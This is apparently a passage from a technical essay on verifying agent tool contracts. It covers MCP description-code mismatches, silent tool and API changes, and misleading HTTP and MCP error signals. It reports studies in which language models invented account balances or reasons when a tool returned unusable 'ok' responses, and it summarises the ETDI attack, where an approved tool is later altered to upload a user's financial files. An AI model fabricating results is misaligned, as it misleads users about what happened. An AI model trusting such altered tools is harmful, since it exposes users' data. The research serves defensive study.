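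### When the description and the code disagree

A false description is worse than a missing frame condition, because the contract's author doesn't realize there is anything to guess. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines such descriptions precisely and counts them.

They treat a tool as a pair $T = (D, C)$. $D$ is everything the model can see, namely the tool's name, input schema and description, and $C$ is the code. From $D$ they derive the functions the tool is supposed to have, $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$, and the effects on its environment that the description discloses, $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$. From $C$ they derive the actual functions and effects, $\Phi_{\text{act}}$ and $\Psi_{\text{act}}$. The tool is inconsistent if

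$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\vee\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}).$$

A tool's functions must match its description exactly, so a tool that does less or more than described is inconsistent. The description must also cover all the tool's effects, but it may list others, such as a file write that never happens. Similarly, a sound contract may allow behaviour that the real tool never shows.

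Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, four for functions and three for effects. Their examples are variations on a tool that searches local files by name. The last column relates each example to the parts of a contract and is not part of their scheme.

| Subtype | Example | What fails in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The tool also searches cloud storage and mixes in the results | Postcondition |
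| Overclaimed functionality | The description offers local and cloud search, but the code searches only local files | Postcondition |
| Misclaimed functionality | The tool deletes the file instead of finding it | Postcondition and frame condition |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description reads "Process local files" | Nobody can write a definite contract |
| Resource overconsumption | The tool indexes the whole disk before each search | Frame condition, if the index stays on the disk |
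| State mutation | The tool gives every user of the machine full access to the folder | Frame condition |
| Data leakage | The tool uploads the search terms to a remote server | Frame condition, if it covers other machines |

Only some of these subtypes violate the *effects* assumption. Overclaiming more often violates the *answers* assumption. For example, a tool that doesn't search the cloud returns an empty list, and the scaffold treats that as evidence that no such file exists there.

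The definition doesn't depend on intent. An attacker can write a false description on purpose, but a developer may also describe a feature before building it, or change the code and forget to update the description.

### How DCIChecker compares them

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that applies this definition without running the tools. It first finds the tools in a server's source code by recognising four common ways that Python developers register them, and extracts the description of each tool that a model would see.

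DCIChecker then collects the code that shows what the tool does, since the function a developer registers may leave most of the work to helper functions. Starting from the registered function, it follows calls to other functions in the same project, down to a depth of 3. It puts these functions into a "code bundle", along with any sensitive operations it finds, such as sending a network request or deleting a file, and the arguments of those operations where it can work them out. It skips routine libraries for tasks like arithmetic and logging.

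The depth limit makes little difference. About 85% of the 9,975 tools whose call chains were measured finished within two layers. For those that reached the third, only 4.7% of the calls leading further down went to more of the project's own code, while 43.3% went to external libraries, which DCIChecker doesn't analyze.

DCIChecker uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare the description with the bundle. Language models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so a direct prompt asks whether the two are consistent and a reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent. If the model finds a fault, it must name the subtype. DCIChecker accepts the label if both answers agree. If they differ, even only about the subtype, a third prompt shows the model both lines of reasoning and asks it to resolve the disagreement.

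The wording of the question greatly affects the results. Shi and colleagues compared the prompts on 400 real tools that they had checked by hand, 197 of which were inconsistent. The direct prompt alone found 47% of the inconsistent tools. The reverse prompt alone found all of them, but more than a fifth of its alarms were false. With arbitration, which 153 of the 400 tools needed, the method found 97.5% of the inconsistent tools (recall), and 96.0% of its alarms were correct (precision).

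DCIChecker does worse on vague descriptions. In a second test, Shi and colleagues altered good examples to make 40 inconsistent ones of each subtype. DCIChecker caught at least 38 of the 40 for six subtypes but only 26 for ambiguous functionality, probably because people also disagree about when a description becomes too vague.

Ordinary security scanners miss most of these inconsistencies. Of the 197 inconsistent tools, Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit flagged 34. Both scanners search code for insecure patterns without checking the tool's description, but a line of code that sends an email is a fault only if the description doesn't mention email.

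### One tool in ten, or rather more

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of the tools, 2,170 had no description at all. If the developer doesn't write one, the Python toolkit for MCP uses the comment at the top of the function. If that is missing too, the model receives only the tool's name and schema.

DCIChecker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of all tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 with descriptions. It found at least one inconsistent tool on 775 servers, or 35%. Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and undeclared effects made up 24.8%.

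One case is a tool for trading on the cryptocurrency exchange MAX. According to its description, a confirmation prompt requires the user's explicit approval before the tool submits an order. The code contains no prompt and submits the order at once. Suppose a company forbids its agent to trade without a person's approval. A prover who trusted the description would put the approval in the tool's contract and leave it out of the scaffold. Every trade would then break the company's rule, but a check on the tool's answers, like Soteria's monitor, would pass each time because the exchange did accept the order.

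In another case, the description offers to convert a "local PDF file" to text, but the code uploads the file to an outside service for conversion. The user gets the right text back, but if the file is a contract, a company that forbids contracts from leaving its own machines has broken its rule. A frame condition that covers only files on the local disk would miss this, because the upload doesn't change those files.

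About 473 of the 1,907 tools, or a quarter, have undeclared effects. That is 2.8% of all the tools with descriptions. The real share is probably higher, because Shi and colleagues count each tool only under its main subtype, even when it fits more than one. For example, they label the trading tool both as overclaimed and as changing state without notice.

If 2.8% of tools had undeclared effects and the faults were independent, an agent with 50 tools would have about a 76% chance of having at least one such tool, but the faults are clustered by server. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the total but accounted for 60.3% of the cases, so an agent whose 50 tools come from a few careful developers runs much less risk. Many undeclared effects are also irrelevant to the rule in question. For example, a tool that keeps a hidden history of weather queries can't cause a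 double charge.

The 97.5% recall does not apply to the full set of tools. Shi and colleagues hand-checked a sample of 400 tools, 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. They found 8 false alarms in the first group and 5 missed faults in the second, so DCIChecker had caught 192 of 197 faults. But it flagged only 11% of all the tools with descriptions, so each missed fault in the sample represents many more tools than each fault it caught.

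The correction is simple, though Shi and colleagues do not make it. Apply each group's error rate to the whole of that group:

$$1{,}907 \times \tfrac{192}{200} \approx 1{,}831 \text{ faults found}, \qquad 15{,}123 \times \tfrac{5}{200} \approx 378 \text{ faults missed.}$$

The total is then about 2,209 inconsistent tools, and

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1{,}831}{2{,}209} \approx 83\%, \qquad \text{prevalence} \approx \frac{2{,}209}{17{,}030} \approx 13\%.$$

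The precision of 96% needs no correction, because it depends only on the flagged group.

These figures are rough because the number of missed faults is estimated from only five examples. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 200 is about 0.8% to 5.7%, or between 120 and 870 missed faults. Recall could therefore be between 68% and 94%, and prevalence between 11.5% and 16%. A flag from DCIChecker is good evidence that a tool's description is false. A tool it passes still has about a 1 in 40 chance of having a false description, which is high for an agent with dozens of tools.

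### An earlier count by server

Li and colleagues published a larger study a few months earlier. Their program, MCPDiff, also builds chains of function calls from source code, in several programming languages. A language model summarises what each chain does and the features described in the repository's description files, such as its README. MCPDiff turns the summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, and uses them to compute how much of the code's behaviour the description covers.

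Of 10,240 servers, 5,303 matched fully and 3,544 matched at 80% or more. Another 1,079 fell between 40% and 80%, and 314 fell below 40%. The last two groups make up about 14% of the servers.

This 13% matches the reweighted 13% for DCIChecker only by coincidence, because MCPDiff counts servers and DCIChecker counts tools. MCPDiff also ignores, by design, features that a description offers but the code lacks, which is the most common subtype in the later study. Li and colleagues report no manual check of MCPDiff's verdicts, so nobody can correct its figure as they can DCIChecker's. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description, it flagged 90 of their 197 inconsistent tools. That comparison favours DCIChecker, because the sample came from its own output. Still, the rebuilt MCPDiff's results differed widely by subtype. On the altered examples, it caught 38 of 40 data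 leaks but only 3 of 40 ambiguous descriptions.

A mismatch between a server and its README also doesn't necessarily mislead an agent. Li and colleagues single out longport-mcp, a server for a brokerage's API, whose documentation leaves out the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. The omission could surprise the person who installs the server, but the model sees the individual tools, and the name `submit_order` makes that tool's purpose fairly clear. Their case against zerops-mcp is stronger. Its documentation describes a read-only connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the server contains an `updateUser` function that modifies user information. A prover who relied on that documentation would give the whole server an empty $W$.

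A server's popularity offers little protection against mismatches. Full matches fell from 53.5% of servers with fewer than 10 GitHub stars to 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. But severe mismatches were rarer among more popular servers, and the 19 most popular had none. A plausible explanation for the drop in full matches is that popular projects are bigger, so their descriptions are more likely to leave something out.

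### Effects behind the wrapper

Both studies analyzed the code of small servers, and much of that code only passes requests on. Of the 7,562 sensitive operations that DCIChecker extracted, 3,606 were network calls. The effect of such a call depends on code at the other end, which neither program can read.

A tool named `delete_customer` might have the description "Deletes a customer" and one line of code that sends a delete request to a billing service. DCIChecker should pass this tool because its description matches its code. But the billing service keeps its records in a database, and databases commonly let designers link tables so that deleting one record also deletes every record that refers to it. In SQL, designers do this by adding `ON DELETE CASCADE` to the link. If the service's designer linked invoices to customers this way, deleting a customer also deletes their invoices, but the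 tool sends the same request and gets the same answer as it would if only the customer were deleted.

Neither study measures how often commercial services do this without documenting it, because those services' code isn't public. Whoever writes a contract for `delete_customer` can ask the provider, try the call on a test account, or assume the worst and put every record that might refer to the customer into $W$, including the invoices and their charges. With that last option, the agent in the invoice example could report an old payment as made after deleting a customer only if the scaffold first called `list_charges` again and found the charge still there.

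## Tools whose behaviour changes while the documentation stays the same

Suppose the billing provider confirms in March that deleting a customer leaves the invoices alone, and a trial on a test account shows the same. The contract for `delete_customer` is correct at that point. In June, the provider's engineers link the two tables, so that each deletion also removes the customer's invoices. The contract is now wrong, even though the documentation still reads "Deletes a customer" and nobody has changed the scaffold, the contract or the proof.

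The *stability* assumption rules out changes in a tool's behaviour while its documentation stays the same. Let $T_d$ be the tool as it behaves on day $d$. The evidence for a contract $C$ dates from day 0, when somebody read the documentation and perhaps tried the tool, so it establishes at most that $T_0 \models C$. An agent that works until day 200 needs $T_d \models C$ for every $d$ from 0 to 200, which the proof assumes.

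### Behaviour that nobody promised

Most providers try not to break their customers' programs, but they judge whether a change is acceptable by what they promised. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once an API has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, promised or not. For example, `list_charges` may always have returned the newest charge first, although its documentation doesn't mention order. A programmer whose scaffold reads only the first entry depends on that order, probably without knowing it. If the provider speeds up the service and the order changes, the scaffold will report an old charge as the latest one, even though the provider has broken no promise.

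Even an addition to an API's responses can cause failures. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, describes a field named `ipTags` that began to appear in responses from Microsoft's Azure networking APIs before the specification listed it. Client programs that couldn't parse an unknown field broke.

A prover who fills gaps in the documentation by trying the tool is in the same position as that programmer, because the contract then includes behaviour the provider never promised to keep. Leaving out every clause the proof doesn't use helps. The invoice proof doesn't need the charges in any particular order, so a clause about order would only add an assumption that could become false.

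### What a caller can notice

Some changes show up in the tool's listing, and others only in its responses. The examples in the table are variations on the payment service.

| What changes | Example | Automatic check that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The schema | `charge` gains an optional `currency` argument | Comparing the schema with a saved copy |
| A default or limit | A charge with no currency is now in dollars, not euros | Comparing schemas, if the schema states the default; otherwise a test call that omits the argument |
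| The meaning under the same schema | The service now reads `amount` as cents | A test call with a known correct result |
| A language model behind the tool | A tool that sorts invoices by type starts to sort some differently | Many test calls, compared statistically |

Schemas are the easiest to check, because the server sends them to every client. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 successive releases of 39 MCP servers and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between releases. In 580 of these, every old call remained valid, so an ordinary compatibility check would not flag the change. But 412 of the 580 also let the agent send something it couldn't send before.

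In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, the tool for running them took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. As a result, a company's list of safe commands written for one shell no longer determines what will run. Ameur and his co-authors judged that at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an argument like this, which decides what a call acts on, where data goes or how the call runs. Two servers accounted for most of the cases that their labelling program flagged, so the count does not show how common such changes are.

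They also checked whether eight clients and scanners ask the user again when an approved tool's schema widens. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine does. VS Code, a widely used code editor, identifies an approved tool by name, so the approval carries over to the new version.

Over a longer period, many tools change or disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest versions, 32.5% of the initial tools had been modified and another 22.1% had been deprecated. GPT-5.4 scored 13.7% lower on its tasks after a language model altered a set of servers to imitate such changes.

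A scaffold can save the schema that the prover used and refuse any call with an argument outside it, as the SchemaCaps prototype does. The agent then can't choose a shell, but it can still make calls that omit the new argument, and the server's code determines how those calls are handled.

### Changed defaults and limits

GitHub's MCP server has a `create_repository` tool with an optional argument for making the new repository private. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found that when callers omit this argument, version 1.4.0 requests a private repository and version 1.3.0 requests a public one. A rollback can therefore expose code, although the upgrade can't. For example, an agent might read the description from version 1.4, correctly omit the argument and wait for a person to approve the call. If an operator restores version 1.3 in the meantime, the approved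 call creates a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the real releases, using a recorder in place of GitHub. Calls that included `private: true` requested a private repository under both versions.

A scaffold can protect against changed defaults by setting every optional argument explicitly. That doesn't work for limits, which often have no argument to set. If a payment service starts limiting `list_charges` to the last 90 days, a scaffold that looks up an invoice the agent charged four months ago will get an empty list and charge the invoice again.

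In ordinary software, changed defaults affect many users. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, in which changed defaults affected 35% of the client programs analysed. Some of these changes are improvements, but a contract that describes the old default still becomes false. In an example from Chen, Bi and colleagues, a new default for one scikit-learn classifier raised its accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82.

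### The same schema with a new meaning

A tool's code can start to treat the same arguments differently without any change to the tool's listing. Kim and Kang give the example of DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 carried out a call that changed the database, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. If a prover wrote a contract from the newer version, it would be correct until somebody reinstalled the older one. A tool's behaviour can also change because of something outside its code, as with the routing change that set off an outage in Azure.

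Most breaking changes may well be changes in behaviour. In one study in the review by Chen, Bi and colleagues, changes in behaviour made up 1,034 of 1,519 breaking changes (68.1%) in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. According to *Who Broke Me?*, the packages' maintainers had marked these changes as breaking, so the count leaves out any that nobody announced. Of the 21 studies in the review that deal with kinds of change, 18 examined changes to the interface and only 9 examined changes to behaviour. A program can compare two interfaces directly, but finding a change in behaviour takes a test that happens to exercise that behaviour.

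In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of 59 read-only tools on 16 real MCP servers, then sent identical requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

Three of the seven tools report the weather, so their answers should change. Another three gave differently worded error messages after a reinstall, because pinning the servers' versions did not pin the version of a library they depend on. The seventh recommends pages from the documentation of Amazon's cloud services. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers differed from the originals by 0.10 after one day and by 1.00 after 55 days. The team attributes the change to the service the tool queries but did not find the cause.

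None of these changes looks malicious, and most of them probably wouldn't have violated a sensible contract. The new error messages are the most likely to cause damage, because a scaffold that searches an error's text to decide whether to retry could choose wrongly.

### A language model behind the tool

Some tools are language models, such as one that decides whether a letter is a complaint. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a hosted model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address callers use. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that a compliance document may then refer to a different model from the one customers get.

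A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has changed, because the same model can answer the same question in different ways. A monitor has to compare the probabilities of answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to do this. A language model computes a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next, and some providers return these probabilities as logarithms. The monitor requests one token every hour and looks for a sudden shift in the probabilities. The researchers tracked 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. They used a high alarm threshold, 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, but had no independent record of when the models had changed.

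An alarm also doesn't show whether the tool still recognises a complaint. A prover can avoid relying on this by treating the model inside the tool like the agent's own model and assuming only that it answers "yes" or "no". The proof then holds even if the answer is wrong, so it also holds if the model is replaced.

### How long a set of contracts lasts

Suppose each of $n$ tools changes at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, counting only changes that break its contract. If the rate is constant, one tool stays unchanged for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the tools also change independently of each other, the probabilities multiply:

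$$P(\text{no tool has changed by time } t) = \left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^n = e^{-n\lambda t}.$$

If an agent has 20 tools and each breaks its contract once every two years on average, then $\lambda = 0.5$ per year. After 30 days, $n\lambda t = 20 \times 0.5 \times 30/365 \approx 0.82$, and the chance that all 20 contracts still hold is $e^{-0.82} \approx 44\%$. After 90 days, it is about 8.5%.

That rate is an illustration, but it is close to the rate of change in the ProbeID census. Seven of 59 tools changed in eleven weeks, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.6$, or about 0.33 without the weather tools. Twenty such tools would have a 37% chance of all staying unchanged for 30 days at the higher rate, and a 58% chance at the lower. These estimates are too pessimistic because most of those changes would not break a contract. However, the census covered only read-only tools and couldn't detect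 changes that its test calls didn't reach.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because tools on one server often change in the same release. If all 20 always changed together, the chance of no change in 30 days would be the same as for a single tool, $e^{-0.041} \approx 96\%$. For an agent whose tools come from a few servers, the chance is probably between 44% and 96%.

Tools also change at different rates. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry over 89 days. At the median, 1.47% of entries changed per day. Compounded over 30 days, that rate would mean 35.8% of entries changed, but only 11.9% did. Among the servers observed for long enough, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Much of the daily change therefore came from the same entries changing repeatedly.

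For 20 entries drawn at random, the chance that none has changed after 30 days is about 8% using the measured share ($0.881^{20}$) and about 0.01% using the compounded one. These entries hold descriptions, version numbers and addresses, so a change to one may not change what any tool does. Their descriptions changed much less often, at 3.3% in 30 days.

A developer who knows the individual rates can use their sum, $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n$, instead of $n\lambda$. A few servers with high rates will usually account for most of that sum, so replacing them may help more than shortening the list of tools.

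### What version numbers, dates and hashes fix

Under semantic versioning, a release has three numbers, as in 2.4.1. Developers raise the first when a change breaks existing callers, the second for a compatible addition and the third for a compatible bug fix. The numbers record only the developer's opinion of a change, which is often wrong or missing, and they don't prevent a tool's behaviour from changing.

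Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, analysed the published descriptions of 3,075 web APIs on GitHub. Of the 2,148 APIs with at least one clearly breaking change, at most 517 had their major version number (the first number) raised for every such change, as semantic versioning requires. In 1,463 new versions, developers removed a path, the address at which callers reach an operation, without first marking it as deprecated. Only 246 of those versions were major upgrades.

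Installing one exact version of a package, known as pinning, keeps that package unchanged on the user's own machine, though the libraries it depends on can still change unless the user pins those too. A customer can't pin a remote service this way because the provider decides what code runs.

Stripe, a payment company, offers a partial substitute by naming the versions of its API after dates. An account stays on its dated version until the customer upgrades, though the customer can choose another version for a single request by naming it in a header, a line of information sent with the request. Stripe runs its current code for everybody and converts the responses to the older format. The version therefore fixes the format and any behaviour Stripe thinks it can't change without breaking customers' code. Stripe can still make changes it considers compatible, such as adding fields to a response,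 and can change the checks that decide whether a payment looks fraudulent.

Two standard headers give advance notice of changes but don't prevent calls from failing. `Deprecation` gives the date from which the provider advises against using an operation, and `Sunset` gives the date on which the operation is likely to stop responding. A scaffold can forward both to an engineer before calls begin to fail. The headers help with planned removals, but an operation without them may still be removed. In Serbout and Pautasso's sample, 1,211 of the APIs removed at least one path without first marking it as deprecated.

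Language model providers offer dated snapshots. OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` was one release, while `gpt-4o` meant whichever release OpenAI had chosen at the time. A snapshot's weights stay the same if the provider keeps its word, but the safety filters and serving software around the model can still change. The snapshot is also available only until the provider retires it.

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes it. A client can store the hash of a tool's description and schema when the user approves the tool, then compare it with a newly computed hash before later calls. This catches every edit to the hashed text, including many that don't matter. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, asking for approval after every edit to a tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests, 807 of them for changes to a description or title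 alone. Their rule, which requires approval only when the new schema may let the agent send something new, produced 645.

A hash of a tool's description does not detect changes to the code on a remote server. *ETDI* (2025) describes an attack in which a user approves a tool named "Daily Wallpaper", and the provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. If the description and schema stay the same, so does the hash. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to use such hashes to tell an original tool from four altered copies with the same definition. They picked the original 20.2% of the time, compared with 19.0% for random choice.

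If the server runs on the user's own machine, the client can hash the program files instead. A matching hash shows that the server's code hasn't changed, but the services that code calls may have. This is probably why the behaviour of the tool that recommends Amazon's documentation could change while its version stayed the same. A remote server never sends its code to the client, so the client can't hash it.

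The code may also have moved to a different machine. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry. Just over half had changed their description, packages or address, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the protocol doesn't notify clients with the server already installed. A client can record the host when the user approves the server and ask for approval again if the host changes. To detect new code on the same host, it has to repeat its test calls and compare the answers.

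## Error messages and success codes that do not match what happened

The *answers* assumption is that a tool's response accurately describes what the call did. The scaffold may receive a success response, an error or no answer, and the call may have had all, part or none of its effect. Suppose the payment service also offers a tool that charges ten invoices in one call. The table gives an example of each combination of response and effect.

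| Response | None charged | All ten charged | Some charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The service accepts the batch, then fails | The normal case | The response lists the failures in a field few callers read |
| Error | The service rejects the batch | The service charges all ten, then crashes while preparing its response | The service stops at the fourth invoice |
| No answer | The network loses the request | The network loses the response | The service crashes halfway |

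Documentation usually allows for only two of these nine cells, success with the whole effect and an error with no effect, as does the contract for `charge` in the invoice example. A scaffold that treats a missing answer as missing won't draw a false conclusion from the bottom row, although deciding whether to resend the request is hard. The false answers are in the other two rows.

A read has no effect to misreport, but its content can be false, as when a failed lookup comes back as an empty list.

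### Codes that the reference pages qualify

Most remote tools use HTTP, the protocol of the web. Each HTTP response starts with a three-digit status code. Codes from 200 to 299 mean success, codes from 400 to 499 mean something was wrong with the request, and codes from 500 to 599 mean the server failed. Many programs check only this code.

Amazon's storage service, S3, can return the HTTP success code 200 for a copy that failed. According to AWS's reference page *CopyObject*, an error before the copy starts produces an ordinary error code, but an error during the copy arrives inside a 200 response. HTTP puts the code at the start of the response, so a server that begins to respond before it finishes the work has to send the code before the outcome is known. For a copy, then, 200 means only that S3 accepted the request. The operation that completes a large upload behaves the same way, according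 to AWS's *Why do I get a 200 response with "InternalError" or "SlowDown"*.

AWS's own client libraries check for an error embedded in the response, then retry or report it. A tool that sends the HTTP request itself and checks only the status code will report success even though the copy failed. An agent that uses such a tool to move a file, by copying it and then deleting the original, may delete the only copy.

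Batch operations can partly succeed. DynamoDB, an AWS database, can write many items in one call. Each write happens entirely or not at all, but AWS does not guarantee this for the batch as a whole. If requests exceed the table's permitted rate, the response lists the failed writes in a field named `UnprocessedItems`, and the caller can send them again. The DynamoDB connector in Apache Beam, an open-source toolkit for processing large datasets, did not handle these partial failures and lost data. According to the bug report, which has since been resolved, anyone using DynamoDB at scale is "rather likely to run into this".

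Servers sometimes return a misleading error code on purpose. The HTTP standard lets a server hide a resource by returning 404, "not found", to a caller who has no permission to see it, and GitHub does this with private repositories. If a payment service did the same with charges, a scaffold that read 404 as "no charges" would charge a paid invoice again once its permission to view charges expired.

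Someone writing a contract can allow for all of these cases by reading the reference pages closely. But an agent often calls the service through a small server that somebody else wrote, and that server may not pass on everything it receives.

### Failures that arrive as ordinary text

The Model Context Protocol separates two kinds of error. If the client asks for a tool that doesn't exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool runs and fails, the server returns a normal result with the `isError` field set to true and text describing the failure, so that the model can read it and try something else. When the field is missing, the result counts as a success.

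Suppose a payment server catches a refusal from the bank and returns the text "Card declined", but its programmer forgot to set `isError`. The model will probably interpret the text correctly, but the scaffold checks only `isError` and records `charge(i)` as successful. If the model then tries to report the invoice as paid, the scaffold allows it. A careful model wouldn't try, but the proof was supposed to hold for every model.

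Searching the text for words such as "error" is an unreliable way to detect failure, because wording changes and a correct answer may contain the same words. It is safer to require something that a failure message would lack, such as a charge ID in a fixed field, and to treat any other response as an unknown outcome. Even when `isError` is set correctly, a tool that failed may already have changed something.

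### What automated tests of web APIs have found

The best measurements of false status codes come from tests of REST APIs. In these web services, each address represents a thing, such as a customer, that callers can read, change or delete with HTTP requests. The fuzzers that run these tests start from an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable list of an API's operations, arguments and possible responses.

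*REST-ler* (2018) introduced a fuzzer that infers which requests depend on others. On a simple blog service, it triggered a handful of HTTP 500 responses when it used these dependencies and none when it ignored them. Schemathesis, the fuzzer presented in *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (2021), generates inputs from an API's description and can check single requests or sequences.

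Sahin, Zhang and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (2025), and added new experiments in 2026. They ran four fuzzers on 56 open-source APIs, ten times each for ten minutes. CATS got a 500 response from the most operations, an average of 34 per API, and Schemathesis got one from 28. All but three of the APIs returned a 500 to at least one fuzzer. Many of these failures are minor, such as a server that crashes on a malformed date instead of rejecting it.

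Some of the codes are also undocumented. One tested API returned 500 for an operation whose description didn't list that code. The fuzzer counted this as two faults. A contract written from the description would not cover that response.

Older studies of public APIs found similar gaps. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) cites a study in which 40% of 91 API descriptions led to errors when a correct client called the real service. The errors came partly from the descriptions and partly from the services. Another study found at least one mismatch, counting trivial ones, in almost 99% of more than 1,000 descriptions.

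None of these counts shows whether a call had an effect. To find out, a tester has to read the data before and after the call, as Sahin and Arcuri (2026) did in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*. They added nine rules to the fuzzer EvoMaster and ran it five times on each of 36 open-source APIs, for an hour each time. They found 166 faults and checked them by hand. Most were wrong lists of the requests that an address accepts, but three of the rules cover cells of the table.

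| What the test looks for | Response and effect | APIs with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A deletion succeeds, but the item is still there | Success, none | 3 of 36 |
| A request to replace an item succeeds, but some fields keep their old values | Success, partial | 9 of 36 |
| A rejected update changes the item anyway | Error, whole or partial | 0 of 36 |

The first two counts are probably too low. EvoMaster can test a deletion only after making one succeed, and on average it got a success response from 65% of an API's operations. However, about half of the faulty deletions were in WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application built for teaching.

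The zero is harder to interpret because Sahin and Arcuri can't tell whether the APIs have no such faults or their test missed them. They point out that a typical API checks its input first and then saves all changes to one database in a single step, so a rejected request changes nothing. They expect faults in services that change several outside systems in turn. A payment service does roughly that when it charges a card through a bank and then records the charge in its own database. Their test also covers only updates that the server rejects with a code in the 400s. If the bank takes the money and the database then fails, the service will probably return a 500, which the test would not check. For payments, an error that hides a completed charge is one of the most expensive cases in the table, and these experiments barely measure it.

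### Whether the model notices

The model may still spot a false answer that the scaffold accepts. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave language models a faulty calculator and found that they often accepted its wrong results, though a short warning in the prompt helped. Two experiments from 2026 test newer models.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks from a benchmark in which agents manage simulated files, bookings and trades over several steps. The models were a reasoning and a standard version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In each run with a fault, one tool call timed out, failed because the tool had been removed or an argument renamed, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value.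 They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked, so they may not have detected the wrong value in all of the 58.8%.

The reasoning versions flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard ones. Telling Claude to check every result made no measurable difference. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may be less effective when a model has to spot a wrong value mid-task than when it judges a single output on request, as the models in *Tools Fail* did.

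The wrong values did little visible damage to the simulated data. The final data matched a normal run's in 60.4% of those runs, while two normal runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. But the fault changed only what the agent read, so the damage is in what the agent then tells the user, which a test of the final database doesn't measure.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied failures that are easier to recognise. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. An answer counted as dishonest if the model stated a value that the response didn't support, or refused and invented a reason. When the response had the status "error", none of the answers under their main prompt were dishonest. When it had the status "ok", the rate depended on what stood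 in place of the value:

| Content of the "ok" response | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| The word "REDACTED" | 45.3% |
| Corrupted characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Missing field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The overall rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the prompt listed what counts as a failure and required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had failed. This addition worked far better than Kraishan's instruction, probably because a redacted balance is visibly unusable, while one that is 30% too high looks normal.

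Both experiments used simulated tools and tested models released no later than 2025. Sethi and colleagues found higher rates in smaller models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Without waiting for better models, developers can do what Sethi and colleagues suggest and turn hidden failures into explicit errors before the model sees them. A few lines of code in the scaffold can do this for an empty or redacted field, but not for a plausible wrong number.

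### A contract in which an error means "unknown"

The second rule of the invoice example is that any invoice the agent reports as paid must have a charge, and the scaffold accepts a success response to `charge(i)` as evidence of one. Suppose `charge(7)` returns 200 with an error in the body, and the tool checks only the status code. The scaffold then accepts the agent's report that invoice 7 is paid, although it has no charge. Nobody will probably retry the charge, because everyone thinks it went through.

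A false error does the opposite. The invoice has a charge, but the agent has no success answer to show for it. As the invoice example showed, neither proof needs errors to be true, so a safer contract lets an error mean "unknown":

```
charge(i)
  requires  i is an existing invoice
  ensures   on success, n(i) goes up by one
            on error or no answer, n(i) stays as it was
              or goes up by one
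            n(j) stays as it was for every other invoice j
```

The prover can add exceptions where the provider guarantees them. For example, if an MCP server returns a protocol error because the requested tool doesn't exist, no tool ran and nothing changed. The contract also assumes that the outcome is settled when the error arrives, but a request that is still running could add its charge later.

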